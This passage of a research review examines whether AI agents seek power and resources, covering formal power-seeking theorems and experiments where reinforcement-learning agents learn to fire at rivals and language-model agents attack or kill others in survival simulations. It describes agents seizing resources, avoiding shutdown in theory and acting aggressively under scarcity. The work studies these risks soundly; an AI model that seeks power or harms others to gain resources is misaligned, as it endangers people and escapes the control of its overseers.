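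Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Building solar panels is roughly like this, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. They prove that if an agent's utility does not depend on what happens in a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more utility elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

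Caring about a region protects it only up to a point. Let Δ*u* be the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's total, let *u* be the best the agent could do elsewhere without outside resources, and let *U* be what it could do elsewhere with them. The agent still extracts resources if

*U* > *u* + Δ*u*.

For example, suppose the state of a forest can change the agent's utility by at most 5 units. If the agent can get 20 units elsewhere without the wood and 28 with it, every optimal strategy takes something from the forest, because the gain of 8 is more than the agent could lose. If it could get only 23 with the wood, the gain would be 3, and the theorem would not determine whether an optimal strategy takes anything.

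Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently becomes an X. It can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions.

Suppose the agent's region has four 0s and a neighbouring region has four 1s. Using only its own bits, the agent can burn two to convert the other two, which gives it two 1s. If it burns the neighbour's four bits instead, it can convert all four of its own. An agent that is indifferent to the neighbouring region will therefore burn all four bits there. If each 1 there is worth *w* to the agent, leaving them alone gives a total of 4*w* + 2 and burning them gives 4, so the agent spares them if *w* is more than 1/2, but only because they are already set the way it likes. If they were 0s, it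 would burn or convert nearly all of them, whatever the neighbour preferred.

The agent takes resources because it could use more than it has. If all its own bits were already 1s, it would gain nothing by burning the neighbour's. Scarcity in this model depends on the agent's goal, so an agent whose goal has no upper limit is always short of resources, however much it has.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while trading gains it more than taking by force. This is their reply to writers who had argued that powerful AI systems would cooperate because trade, too, is useful for almost any goal. If trade would bring in 30 units of resources and seizure 80, the agent should trade as long as seizure would use up more than 50. A much stronger agent can use up less in seizing resources, so the model predicts that it will take where a weaker one would trade. This supports the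 view that well-supplied agents are the dangerous ones, to the extent that supplies make an agent strong.

An agent can also be too poor to take resources from others, because it must already have whatever a cheap lunch requires at the start. If a raid uses 10 units of fuel and brings back 30, an agent with 5 units cannot carry it out, however badly it needs the 30.

The neighbour in this model makes no decisions, so it cannot shift more of its resources into fighting, as the poorer side can in Hirshleifer's model. The model can represent resistance only as part of the agent's forecast of what its own actions will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limit and suggest that a better model would include similarly powerful agents competing for the same resources.

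### Agents that make mistakes and agents that learn

Real agents seldom find the best possible policy. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can direct it towards different outcomes. Turner also published this extension in a paper with Prasad Tadepalli.

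In the fork example, suppose an agent reaches its favourite end state 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It goes right 90% of the time if its favourite is B, C or D, and 30% of the time if its favourite is A. The agent makes many mistakes, but it is still more likely to go right for three-quarters of possible favourites. Turner also shows that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. In the fork example, the proportion would rise from three-quarters to nine-tenths if there were nine end states on the right and one on the left.

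An agent's skill affects which path gives it more power in practice. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one path leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by taking one particular action out of an astronomical number. A perfect planner has more POWER on the path with three end states (3/4 against 2/3). A beginner can realistically reach only one of those three, so it has more power on the other path (2/3 against 1/2). An agent can therefore become more powerful by learning, without acquiring any resources.

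Training also makes some goals much more likely than others, and counting rearrangements doesn't account for this. Krakovna and Kramar addressed this in 2023 by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that their theorem, like Turner's, supports conclusions about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not about seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that large-scale reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions. Thorstad objects that this goes far beyond what they proved.

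Trained agents can also hoard for a simpler reason than keeping their options open. They can learn a habit under one level of supply that serves them badly under another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop as fast as possible in a forest with many trees, then stripped environments that had fewer.

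### When one agent's power is another's loss

An agent can gain power without harming anyone. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. So each of them has complete power over the toppings. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different pizzas and refused to defer.

Stavrianos and Turner studied constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. We can measure a player's power by the best average payoff it could get, given what the others are doing. If every player is already playing its best reply, each player's power equals the average payoff it actually gets. Because the total is fixed, one player's power can then rise only if another's falls.

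This need not hold when players make mistakes. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both choose at random, each can expect half a point and neither can improve on that. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time, but the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each then has the power to get the whole point, so their powers add up to 2 although there is only one point to win.

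Two hungry agents could both gain by planting more apple trees, and both could lose if a fight destroyed the trees they have, so a shortage does not by itself create a constant-sum game. Competition under a strict population cap is closer to constant-sum, because planting trees does not create more places in the population. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

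### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have with the claim that the agent should pursue them. The first may be true, but the second does not follow from it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because the money is not worth the time and the risk of failure. Similarly, whether an agent should take a rival's apples depends on the downsides of taking them and on what else the agent could do.

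To test the thesis, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it is likely to make. In a one-off choice between gaining resources and leaving them, the agent is equally likely to prefer either outcome. But a one-off choice leaves out the main reason for wanting resources, which is that they are useful later. In sequences of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open. He argues that this differs from a bias towards resources, survival or power in the ordinary sense. Killing a rival, for example, may close off options because the agent can no longer trade with it.

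Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards leaving less to chance. The second works slightly against aggression, because a fight with an uncertain result is a gamble. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is less often extreme than the value of a single outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between one certain outcome and two 50-50 gambles, each between a different pair of outcomes. If the values it places on outcomes follow a bell curve, the certain option is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. A desperate agent may prefer to gamble, but calling it desperate already assumes something about what it wants.

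Thorstad distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: power would help many agents achieve their goals, many agents will pursue it, and many will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish the third claim, and points out that most people who want money do not rob banks, because they also value other things. The second claim is the important one for small-scale aggression, such as firing at a rival over apples, because an agent can do this without seeking to disempower humanity.

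Thorstad's objection to counting goals applies on any scale. Suppose we add Dreamland to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions make it best to go there. Thorstad argues that if agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because they would see that all its states are much alike, he argues that we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states.

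The same problem affects the fork. If we describe A as three rooms and let the agent choose one to stay in, there are three end states on each side, and a patient agent goes left for half of all goals instead of a quarter. Only the detail of our description has changed. The theorems are still valid for the graphs they describe, but to apply them to a real agent, we need a reason to think it would value the different states differently.

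Thorstad also argues that designers have more control than the theorems allow for. In the universe-of-bits model, they could give a large weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into it. In his 2026 paper he adds that language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. This is weak evidence about how models behave, since a model may answer a hypothetical question well and still take from others when that would help it finish a task.

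### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney accepts that earlier theorems rely on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and he looks for a more general result. An agent in his framework chooses between positions, each of which offers a range of lotteries (sets of probabilities over final outcomes). The agent has more power when this range is wider. Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would do, under four definitions of "wider".

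| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| A range that extends past the other's in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Everything the other offers and more, after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
| A range that extends past the other's in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | More likely to choose it than the other |

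An all-purpose resource such as money, energy or compute may give an agent more options of every kind, because it helps with almost any goal. This partly supports the idea that agents will seek resources, although Tarsney notes that real resources rarely help with everything. Most real choices also close some options while opening others, and in those cases it may be that none of the four definitions applies.

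Tarsney proves that no definition of power can fill this gap without more information about what agents want. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent's goal | Value of ruling one out | Value of making one likelier |
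|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that most wants to avoid one disaster prefers a position that rules it out, while an agent that most wants one outcome prefers a position that makes it more likely. Ranking the two positions by power can't predict both choices. So if one resource protects an agent and another expands what it can achieve, assuming that the agent wants power isn't enough to predict which resource it will seek.

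The prediction becomes much firmer when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for the agent, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to have relatively little predictive value for agents in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and absolute power is out of reach.

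Even then, an agent's present prospects affect how much it will risk. Suppose great power would be worth 0.9 to an agent and a failed attempt 0. If its prospects without trying are worth 0.5, it should accept up to a 44% chance of failure. If they are worth 0.85, it should accept less than 6%. Agents that could win great power but expect little without it have the strongest reason to try. Large reserves make success more likely but also tend to improve an agent's prospects if it does nothing, so they could make it either more or less willing to try. A strong agent that expects to decline has good chances now but poor prospects later, as in the preventive attacks of the contest models.

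### Holding, taking and starting position

Of these models, only Benson-Tilsen and Soares's includes a stock of resources that limits what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues include the possibility that the agent is switched off, but their model has no resource that the agent uses up by acting. None of the single-agent theorems includes copying, a population cap or a rival that chooses how to respond. The constant-sum result includes other players, but it describes how the players' power is related and does not predict when one will attack.

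POWER also does not distinguish defence from expansion. Suppose one agent can reach three end states, and a rival is about to cut it off from two of them. Another agent can reach only one, but could seize two more from a rival. Each ends up with a POWER of 3/4 if it acts and 1/2 if it does nothing. By this measure, they have the same reason to use force, although the first would be defending and the second expanding. To tell them apart, we need a record of who held what beforehand, which POWER does not include. The agent in the universe of bits likewise gives no special weight to bits it already held.

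The agent's starting position affects how much it can gain or lose. The table uses the earlier formula, *n*/(*n* + 1), for independent rewards between 0 and 1.

| End states within reach | POWER | Loss from one fewer | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

Agents with few options gain the most from taking another. However many options an agent has, it loses more value from losing one than it gains from adding one, so it should give up more to defend an option than to acquire one. With ten end states, this difference is tiny.

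This pattern depends on each extra resource opening one more option. If an option requires 10 units of energy, an agent with 9 can gain that option by taking one unit from a rival, while an agent with 3 would gain no new option. The poorer agent would then have less reason to attack for a single unit.

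## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning agents

The theorems on POWER describe what agents would do if they could already find good policies. Reinforcement-learning agents start by acting at random, so they have to discover that removing a rival can increase their reward. An experimenter can change the food supply, train a new set of agents and see whether they still discover this.

### Gathering

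Leibo and colleagues trained two agents together in Gathering, each with its own deep Q-network. This is a neural network that takes in what the agent can see, here a window reaching 15 squares ahead, and estimates how much discounted reward would follow from each possible action. The agents had eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing and standing still. Training moves the estimate for an action towards

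*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward the agent received and max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the situation that followed. Firing earns no reward, so its estimate can rise only through the second term. An agent has to learn that time alone with the apples is valuable, that a hit leads to it and that aiming leads to a hit.

Agents in training sometimes act at random to learn what each action does. These agents acted at random on every step at first and on 10% of steps by the end. By then, even an agent that had learned never to fire would still have fired about once in 80 steps.

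The researchers varied how many steps a picked apple took to return and how many steps a rival stayed out of the game after being hit twice. They trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

Agents became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or when hits removed a rival for a long time. They fired less when apples returned quickly or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose, so the aggression was not due to a lack of training.

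To see what kind of game the agents were playing, the researchers matched policies from the most peaceful and most aggressive settings against each other and estimated the payoffs R, S, T and P. When the game was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time, so P was higher than S.

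The Gathering experiment varied the supply of food, and both agents faced the same shortage. Neither agent could starve or store food for later. The experiment is therefore good evidence that slow supply can raise aggression between learning agents, but it does not show whether the poorer of two agents is more likely to attack.

### Why firing paid

Firing a shot in Gathering deducts no points, but an agent misses apples while it chases and aims. In a hypothetical example, an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, needs 10 steps to hit its rival twice, and then has 25 steps alone. The agents split the apples equally while both are in play.

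| Apples growing per step | Apples missed while aiming | Extra apples while alone | Does firing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.5 | No |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0 | No |

Leibo and colleagues found that agents were peaceful when apples were very abundant. They explain that an agent picking one apple per step is already picking as fast as it can, so it gains nothing by removing its rival.

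Firing still yields a net gain in the poorest row because an agent that spends ten steps aiming misses only one apple. Under economic defendability, a poor patch may not be worth defending because driving off a rival uses energy. Firing in Gathering uses no energy, so scarcity reduces both the apples an agent gains by firing and the apples it misses while aiming. If each shot also used one apple's worth of energy, the two hits would use 2 apples' worth, and firing would still yield a net gain at 0.5 apples per step but not in the poorest row. The steady rise of aggression with scarcity may therefore depend on shots using no energy.

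Later versions of these games often kept the rule that neither firing nor being hit directly changes an agent's reward. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes one such game, HarvestPatch, in which agents gather apples. A hit removes the victim for 50 steps, and an agent has to wait four steps between shots.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents became more aggressive as the removal time, which they called the "conflict cost", increased. Longer removal harms the victim more, but it also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. In the first row of the table, a removal of 5 steps would bring the attacker half an extra apple, too little to make up for the one missed while aiming, whereas a removal of 25 steps would bring 2.5. The rise in aggression is therefore not evidence that agents ignore the dangers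 of fighting. The Hawk-Dove game differs because C falls only on the loser, so raising it makes fights rarer.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by withholding the absent agent's share of the apples, so that removal would harm the victim without giving the attacker more apples. If agents still fired more as removals grew longer, they would probably be doing so to avoid losing playing time themselves.

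### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping the game the same. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, except when apples were very abundant. The first row of the table shows why. With a discount factor of 0.99, the apples missed while aiming are worth about 0.96 and the extra apples afterwards about 2.0, so firing increases the agent's discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the missed apples are worth about 0.65 and the extra apples about 0.32, so firing reduces it.

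Each agent learned from a stored batch of its recent steps, and agents that stored a million steps fired less than agents that stored 100,000. The researchers suggest that extra experience with a rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, which would have made attacks less worthwhile.

Agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity, according to *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's own summary of the work. A second game gave the opposite result, so more capable agents are not always more aggressive.

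In that game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves can cooperate by meeting first and hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other. Larger networks made wolves less likely to capture the prey alone, while patience and experience had the same effects as in Gathering.

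In the apple-picking game, hitting a moving rival requires more attention to the other agent than picking apples does. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks helped agents learn the harder strategy in each game, which was hostile in the apple-picking game and cooperative in Wolfpack. The Wolfpack experiments varied the reward for hunting together and the distance within which wolves shared it, but not the supply of prey, so they don't test the effect of scarcity.

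In a more recent study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) also finds that the effect of capability depends on the environment. The AI agents in the study repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource without knowing how many agents it can serve or how many others there are. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater variety of AI models made overload more common, but the formation of tribes reduced it. According to Johnson, whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depends entirely on the ratio of capacity to population.

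This ratio does not distinguish low supply from crowding. Overload also differs from firing at a rival, because agents can crowd one another out without targeting anyone.

The way agents learn can also change how much conflict occurs. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tested a method called Emergent Trust Learning on agents that harvest tiles on a grid and are rewarded only for what they collect themselves. Over 30 runs, agents with the method had fewer conflicts per step in the long term than similar agents without it, and they earned good returns without exhausting the map. Agents can therefore learn restraint without a reward for helping others. The study counted clashes over resources but did not test whether poorer agents started them.

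### Gathering with written programs

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also used Gathering, with ten agents. Instead of training neural networks, it had language models write a program that all ten agents ran. The model revised the program three times using feedback on its performance. In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received four measures of how the group was doing, including how equally the agents shared the apples and how many agents were in play.

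The models wrote elaborate combat routines when given only the average reward, but when they also received the extra measures, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories, and the agents never fired. Apples reappeared at the same rate in both conditions, so a change in supply could not explain the difference.

The fighting achieved very little. Programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro collected 4.58 apples per step with the average reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures. Those written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 collected 3.47 and 3.53. The score was the average over all ten agents, so an agent could not raise it by taking a rival's apples. Scoring the average removes the greed that could motivate an agent in the original game.

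The study therefore does not repeat the 2017 experiment or change what is known about how scarcity affects selfish agents, but it does show that dividing the map peacefully can be at least as productive as fighting. A simple Q-learning agent, which learned by trial and error using a table instead of a neural network, managed only 0.77 apples per step, even with some reward for cooperating. A weak learner's behaviour may reflect what it failed to discover as much as what would have earned the most reward.

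### The commons game

In Gathering, a picked apple always returns after the same wait, so heavy picking does not reduce the later supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a commons game in which an apple grows back faster when there are more apples nearby. Regrowth takes 10 steps on average with five or more apples within two squares, 20 with three or four, and 100 with one or two. If agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there again until the next game.

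Twelve agents learned together, each rewarded only for the apples it collected. They used the same kind of network as in Gathering. A single hit removed an agent for 25 steps. As before, neither firing nor being hit directly changed any agent's score.

Rewards alone could not reveal what was happening to the group, so the researchers introduced four social measures.

| Measure | What it records |
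|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected per step by all agents together |
| Equality | 1 − Σ\|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*\| / (2*N* Σ*Rᵢ*), where *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s total and *N* the number of agents |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play |

If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, equality is 0.75. Sustainability is about 500 if agents pick apples steadily throughout a 1,000-step game, but about 250 if they exhaust the supply halfway through. If hits remove agents 120 times in a game, the group loses 3,000 agent-steps and peace falls from 12 to 9.

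Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, agents wandered and picked apples as they found them. Firing brought them no benefit, so they learned not to do it and peace rose. The researchers called this phase "naïvety".

In the second phase, "tragedy", the agents had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map by about the middle of each game. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. An agent alone on a small map had learned to harvest sustainably, so the failure came from sharing the supply. When one agent left an apple to help the patch recover, another could take it.

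The third phase, "maturity", began after about 1,500 games. Fighting broke out where apples were very scarce, as agents had discovered that they could hit a rival to stop it from taking apples they wanted. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce, and eventually when apples were plentiful. Peace kept declining, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

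Fighting probably caused at least part of the harvest's recovery. Removed agents could not eat, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the beam, agents often exhausted the supply and sustainability ended up considerably lower.

The agents seem to have learned to fight when apples were scarce, and they kept fighting once apples were plentiful. An observer who saw only the final games, with many apples and a lot of fighting, might conclude that abundance causes aggression. In this game, a rival remains a threat even when there is enough food for both agents, because the rival's harvesting slows the growth of future apples.

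The agents created scarcity by overharvesting while their skill at moving and aiming was also changing, whereas Leibo and colleagues set the level of scarcity themselves in Gathering. Peace measures only the effects of hits, so it can fall because agents aim better, even if they fire no more often. The order of events supports the idea that fighting began in scarcity, but comparing groups with different supplies would give stronger evidence of cause. The experiment kept the number of agents at twelve, so it did not test crowding directly either.

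### Does fighting always save the commons?

Later results make the recovery look less dependable. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a collection of games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. One game, Commons Harvest: Open, is a version of the commons game with 16 agents and slower regrowth. Even with many apples nearby, a missing apple takes an average of 40 steps to grow back.

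The researchers trained agents on it for a billion steps with three newer algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. Selfish agents collected about 16 apples each per game, while agents that acted at random collected 30. The selfish agents had reached the tragedy but not recovered from it, even though they could fire at one another. Agents that learned from the group's shared reward collected between 51 and 66.

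Fighting does not reliably save an overcrowded commons. The scores do not measure how often the selfish agents fired, so we cannot tell whether they fought to no effect or hardly fought. Slower regrowth and a larger group may both have made recovery harder.

The agents with shared rewards, which had shown restraint, harvested much less when outsiders joined them. When two visitors that tended to fire and overharvest joined 14 of these agents, the residents' harvest fell from 51–66 apples each to 16–25. With six such visitors and ten residents, it fell to 5–13. The selfish residents had already depleted their own supply, and their harvest stayed at about 16.

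*SocialJax* (2025), a newer set of test games, includes the same kind of open commons. It compared cooperators, trained on a common reward, with defectors, trained on their own individual rewards. A single defector severely reduced the other players' returns. This repeats an important part of the earlier finding, that a few selfish harvesters can create scarcity for everyone. But defectors are defined here by how they were trained, and they may cause this harm by eating too much, without firing at other players.

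### One armed agent among twelve

Perolat and colleagues also ran a version of the commons game in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. This agent learned to control a small part of the map and drive the others away from it. It collected more apples than they did and harvested its territory sustainably. The eleven unarmed agents exhausted the larger area left to them.

The armed agent started with no territory, so the shots that first cleared the area were expansionist. Later shots at agents trying to enter were defensive.

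This is the only founding experiment in which the researchers deliberately gave individuals different positions, but they varied the ability to fight, not reserves or access to food. The armed agent became rich because it could exclude others. Someone who ranked the agents by harvest would find that the richest was also the most aggressive, and might wrongly infer that its wealth had made it attack.

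The researchers compared groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did. If every agent followed that incentive, all twelve would use the beam, but the group collected the most when only five did.

On maps with enclosed areas that had only one entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead faded if the areas were equally productive, but if apples grew faster in one area, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls. An agent that learns to defend a place slightly earlier than others can therefore stay richer, provided the place is easy to defend and better than the alternatives.

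Melting Pot contains a similar comparison. The table gives the average number of apples each selfish agent collected with its training partners.

| Learning algorithm | Open field | Rooms that one agent can defend | Rooms that need two defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 16.1 | 50.6 | 19.5 |
| OPRE | 16.2 | 52.9 | 19.0 |
| V-MPO | 16.3 | 99.4 | 21.1 |

Agents that can hold a room alone have a reason to leave some apples to regrow, since nobody else will take them. When a room has two entrances, its defender needs a reliable partner to guard the other one and harvest with restraint. The agents mostly failed to learn this kind of cooperation. The result was the same with three algorithms, which is good evidence that ease of exclusion affects how well selfish learners manage a shared resource, as economic defendability would suggest. But higher returns don't measure aggression, since defending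 a secure room may take very few shots once rivals have learned to stay away.

### Crowding in the Survivor runs

Adding agents is another way to create scarcity. Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, tested a training method on a game called Survival, or Survivor. They placed 160 food items in the middle of a map and ran 200-step games with two populations. The smaller had 225 or 230 agents (the paper gives both figures), and the larger had 630.

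Across 100 games after training, an average of 227 agents survived in the smaller population and 490 in the larger. Agents in the smaller population gathered food and almost never killed each other. In the larger population, agents close to the food rushed to eat it, while those farther away, near the walls, formed groups and attacked.

Both populations were short of food, with about 0.7 items per agent in the smaller one and 0.25 in the larger. The shortage in the smaller population was not enough to start widespread killing. The larger population also had more than seven times as many pairs of agents, and more of its members began beyond the reach of food. Because this experiment varied crowding, hunger may not account for all the extra killing.

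Comparing agents near the food with those far from it gives more direct evidence about resource position. Agents went for food when they could see it and attacked when they could not. They all ran the same policy, so their behaviour differed because of what they observed, not because some had learned to be more hostile. This supports the prediction that poor access to resources leads to aggression, even among agents with identical training.

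The rewards allow a simpler explanation. An agent earned 5 points for eating an item, lost 0.1 for attacking alone, and earned 1 for attacking as part of a group. An agent with no food in sight could therefore earn points by joining an attack, even if the victim's death brought it no closer to food.

The training method also aimed to increase the total reward of all the agents. If three agents attacked and killed a fourth, the attackers could gain a total of 3 points while the victim lost 1 for dying, so the total reward rose by 2, not counting what the victim might have earned later. The shared policy could therefore favour some killings even though training counted every agent's reward.

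Khan and colleagues wanted to show that their method could handle hundreds of agents, not to isolate the causes of conflict. A better test of how position affects aggression would randomly assign agents to positions near or far from the food, give each the same number of nearby rivals, and remove the reward for group attacks. If the distant agents still attacked more, that would be much stronger evidence that poor access to food causes aggression.

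### Forgotten self-defence

Peaceful agents may do well among themselves and still be unprepared for an attack. Melting Pot tests this in a game called Territory: Rooms, in which nine agents begin in separate rooms whose walls are made of resources they can claim. A resource has a 1% chance per step of producing a point, beginning 100 steps after an agent claims it. A resource claimed at the start and kept for all 1,000 steps therefore produces about 9 points on average.

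Agents can also fire at the walls and at each other. Two hits permanently destroy a piece of wall. An agent that gets hit is out for the rest of the game, and its resources become available to anyone. A raid can open up a lot of territory, but it also destroys resources and leaves the raider's own room undefended.

In one test, eight agents that had trained together met a single aggressive stranger. The stranger's own reward did not favour violence, but it had trained alongside agents that earned extra reward for destructive firing. According to Leibo and colleagues, agents that can still defend themselves should do much better in this test than agents that divide resources just as fairly but have lost that ability. A second test placed one agent among eight of these aggressors. The table gives the average return per tested agent.

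| Learning algorithm | With its training partners | Eight residents and one aggressor | One visitor and eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| OPRE | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| V-MPO | 54 | 128 | 6 |

For two of the algorithms, a single aggressor reduced the residents' returns by a fifth to a third. V-MPO agents did better with the aggressor than among themselves, and the reason is not clear from the scores. Agents from all three algorithms did very badly as lone visitors.

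An A3C agent avoided those low returns by training directly among the eight aggressors. It earned 273, ten times as much as the A3C agent that had trained with its usual partners. Aggressors often fight each other, so a visitor can wait for a battle and then claim the territory of the agents knocked out. The ordinary agents had seldom needed this skill, so inexperience is a likely reason they failed. The best response to aggression was also partly expansionist, because the visitor took land it had never held.

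These tests varied the neighbours but kept the supply of resources the same. They did not compare rich residents with poor ones, or crowded maps with empty ones, so they can show that agents are vulnerable but not that hunger or wealth caused attacks.

In Territory: Inside Out, a later game from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents start at the edge of the map and move inwards to claim resources. Residents that meet an aggressor can fight it off or flee to unoccupied land. They can flee only while some land is free, so the same agents might turn to force on a more crowded map, though the tests do not measure this.

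In 2023, the *Melting Pot Contest* used the Melting Pot games to test how well researchers' agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the contest scored agents by their average return, on a scale where 1 matched the best baseline and 0 the worst. A group that fought off an invader could receive the same score as one that fled to free land, so returns alone would not show which had happened.

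## Language-model agents in survival simulations

The agents in Gathering played thousands of games before they learned that hitting a rival could bring them more apples, but a language-model agent can attack on its first turn. At each step, a program describes the situation to the model in words, lists the available actions and carries out the one the model chooses. The model's habits come from its training text, which includes many stories of famine, rivalry and self-sacrifice.

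The models in these simulations do not change during a run. An agent can learn only from a record of recent events, which the program adds to each new description. When *The Energy Society* removed this record, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of those that competing agents attempted, probably because the agents could no longer see how often they had failed. Slow-growing apples gradually trained the agents in Gathering to be aggressive, but a shortage can't train a language-model agent this way. It can only bring out responses that the model is already capable of, and which ones appear may depend on how the experimenter describes the shortage.

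### Energy, offspring and a full world

Masumori and Ikegami adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Their version has 900 squares. Each food source provides 50 units of energy, enough for 25 moves, and sending a message uses 1 unit. An agent can give energy to a neighbour or kill it and take its energy. The instructions set no goal, but they state that agents can "attack and kill" others. Each agent keeps notes from its last three steps.

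In the experiment where the population could grow freely, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Most had an offspring soon after reaching the required 150 units, though some built up much larger reserves first.

The longer runs, in which agents could attack and share, had the cap of 60, which in theory gives a well-fed agent a reason to kill. The agents had the information to work this out, since their instructions stated the cap and each description included the number of agents alive. But agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, which often tried to reproduce and rarely shared, mostly settled in their food patches at the cap and did not attack.

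GPT-4o agents kept exploring even when they had enough energy. They often shared and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, and tended to share less when they attacked more. Masumori and Ikegami did not vary the cap, so we can't tell whether it caused any of these attacks.

### Two agents and no food

In the harshest test, the two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each. An agent could double its energy by killing the other. The extra energy would only delay its own death, but the agents could see only nearby squares, so the possibility of finding food farther away may have influenced their choices.

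The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared. In the "game" version, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, "You are a player in a simulation game." The last column comes from a separate test, in which they ordered an agent to fetch treasure and warned it that the poison on the way would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in the "game" version | Shared | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
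|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
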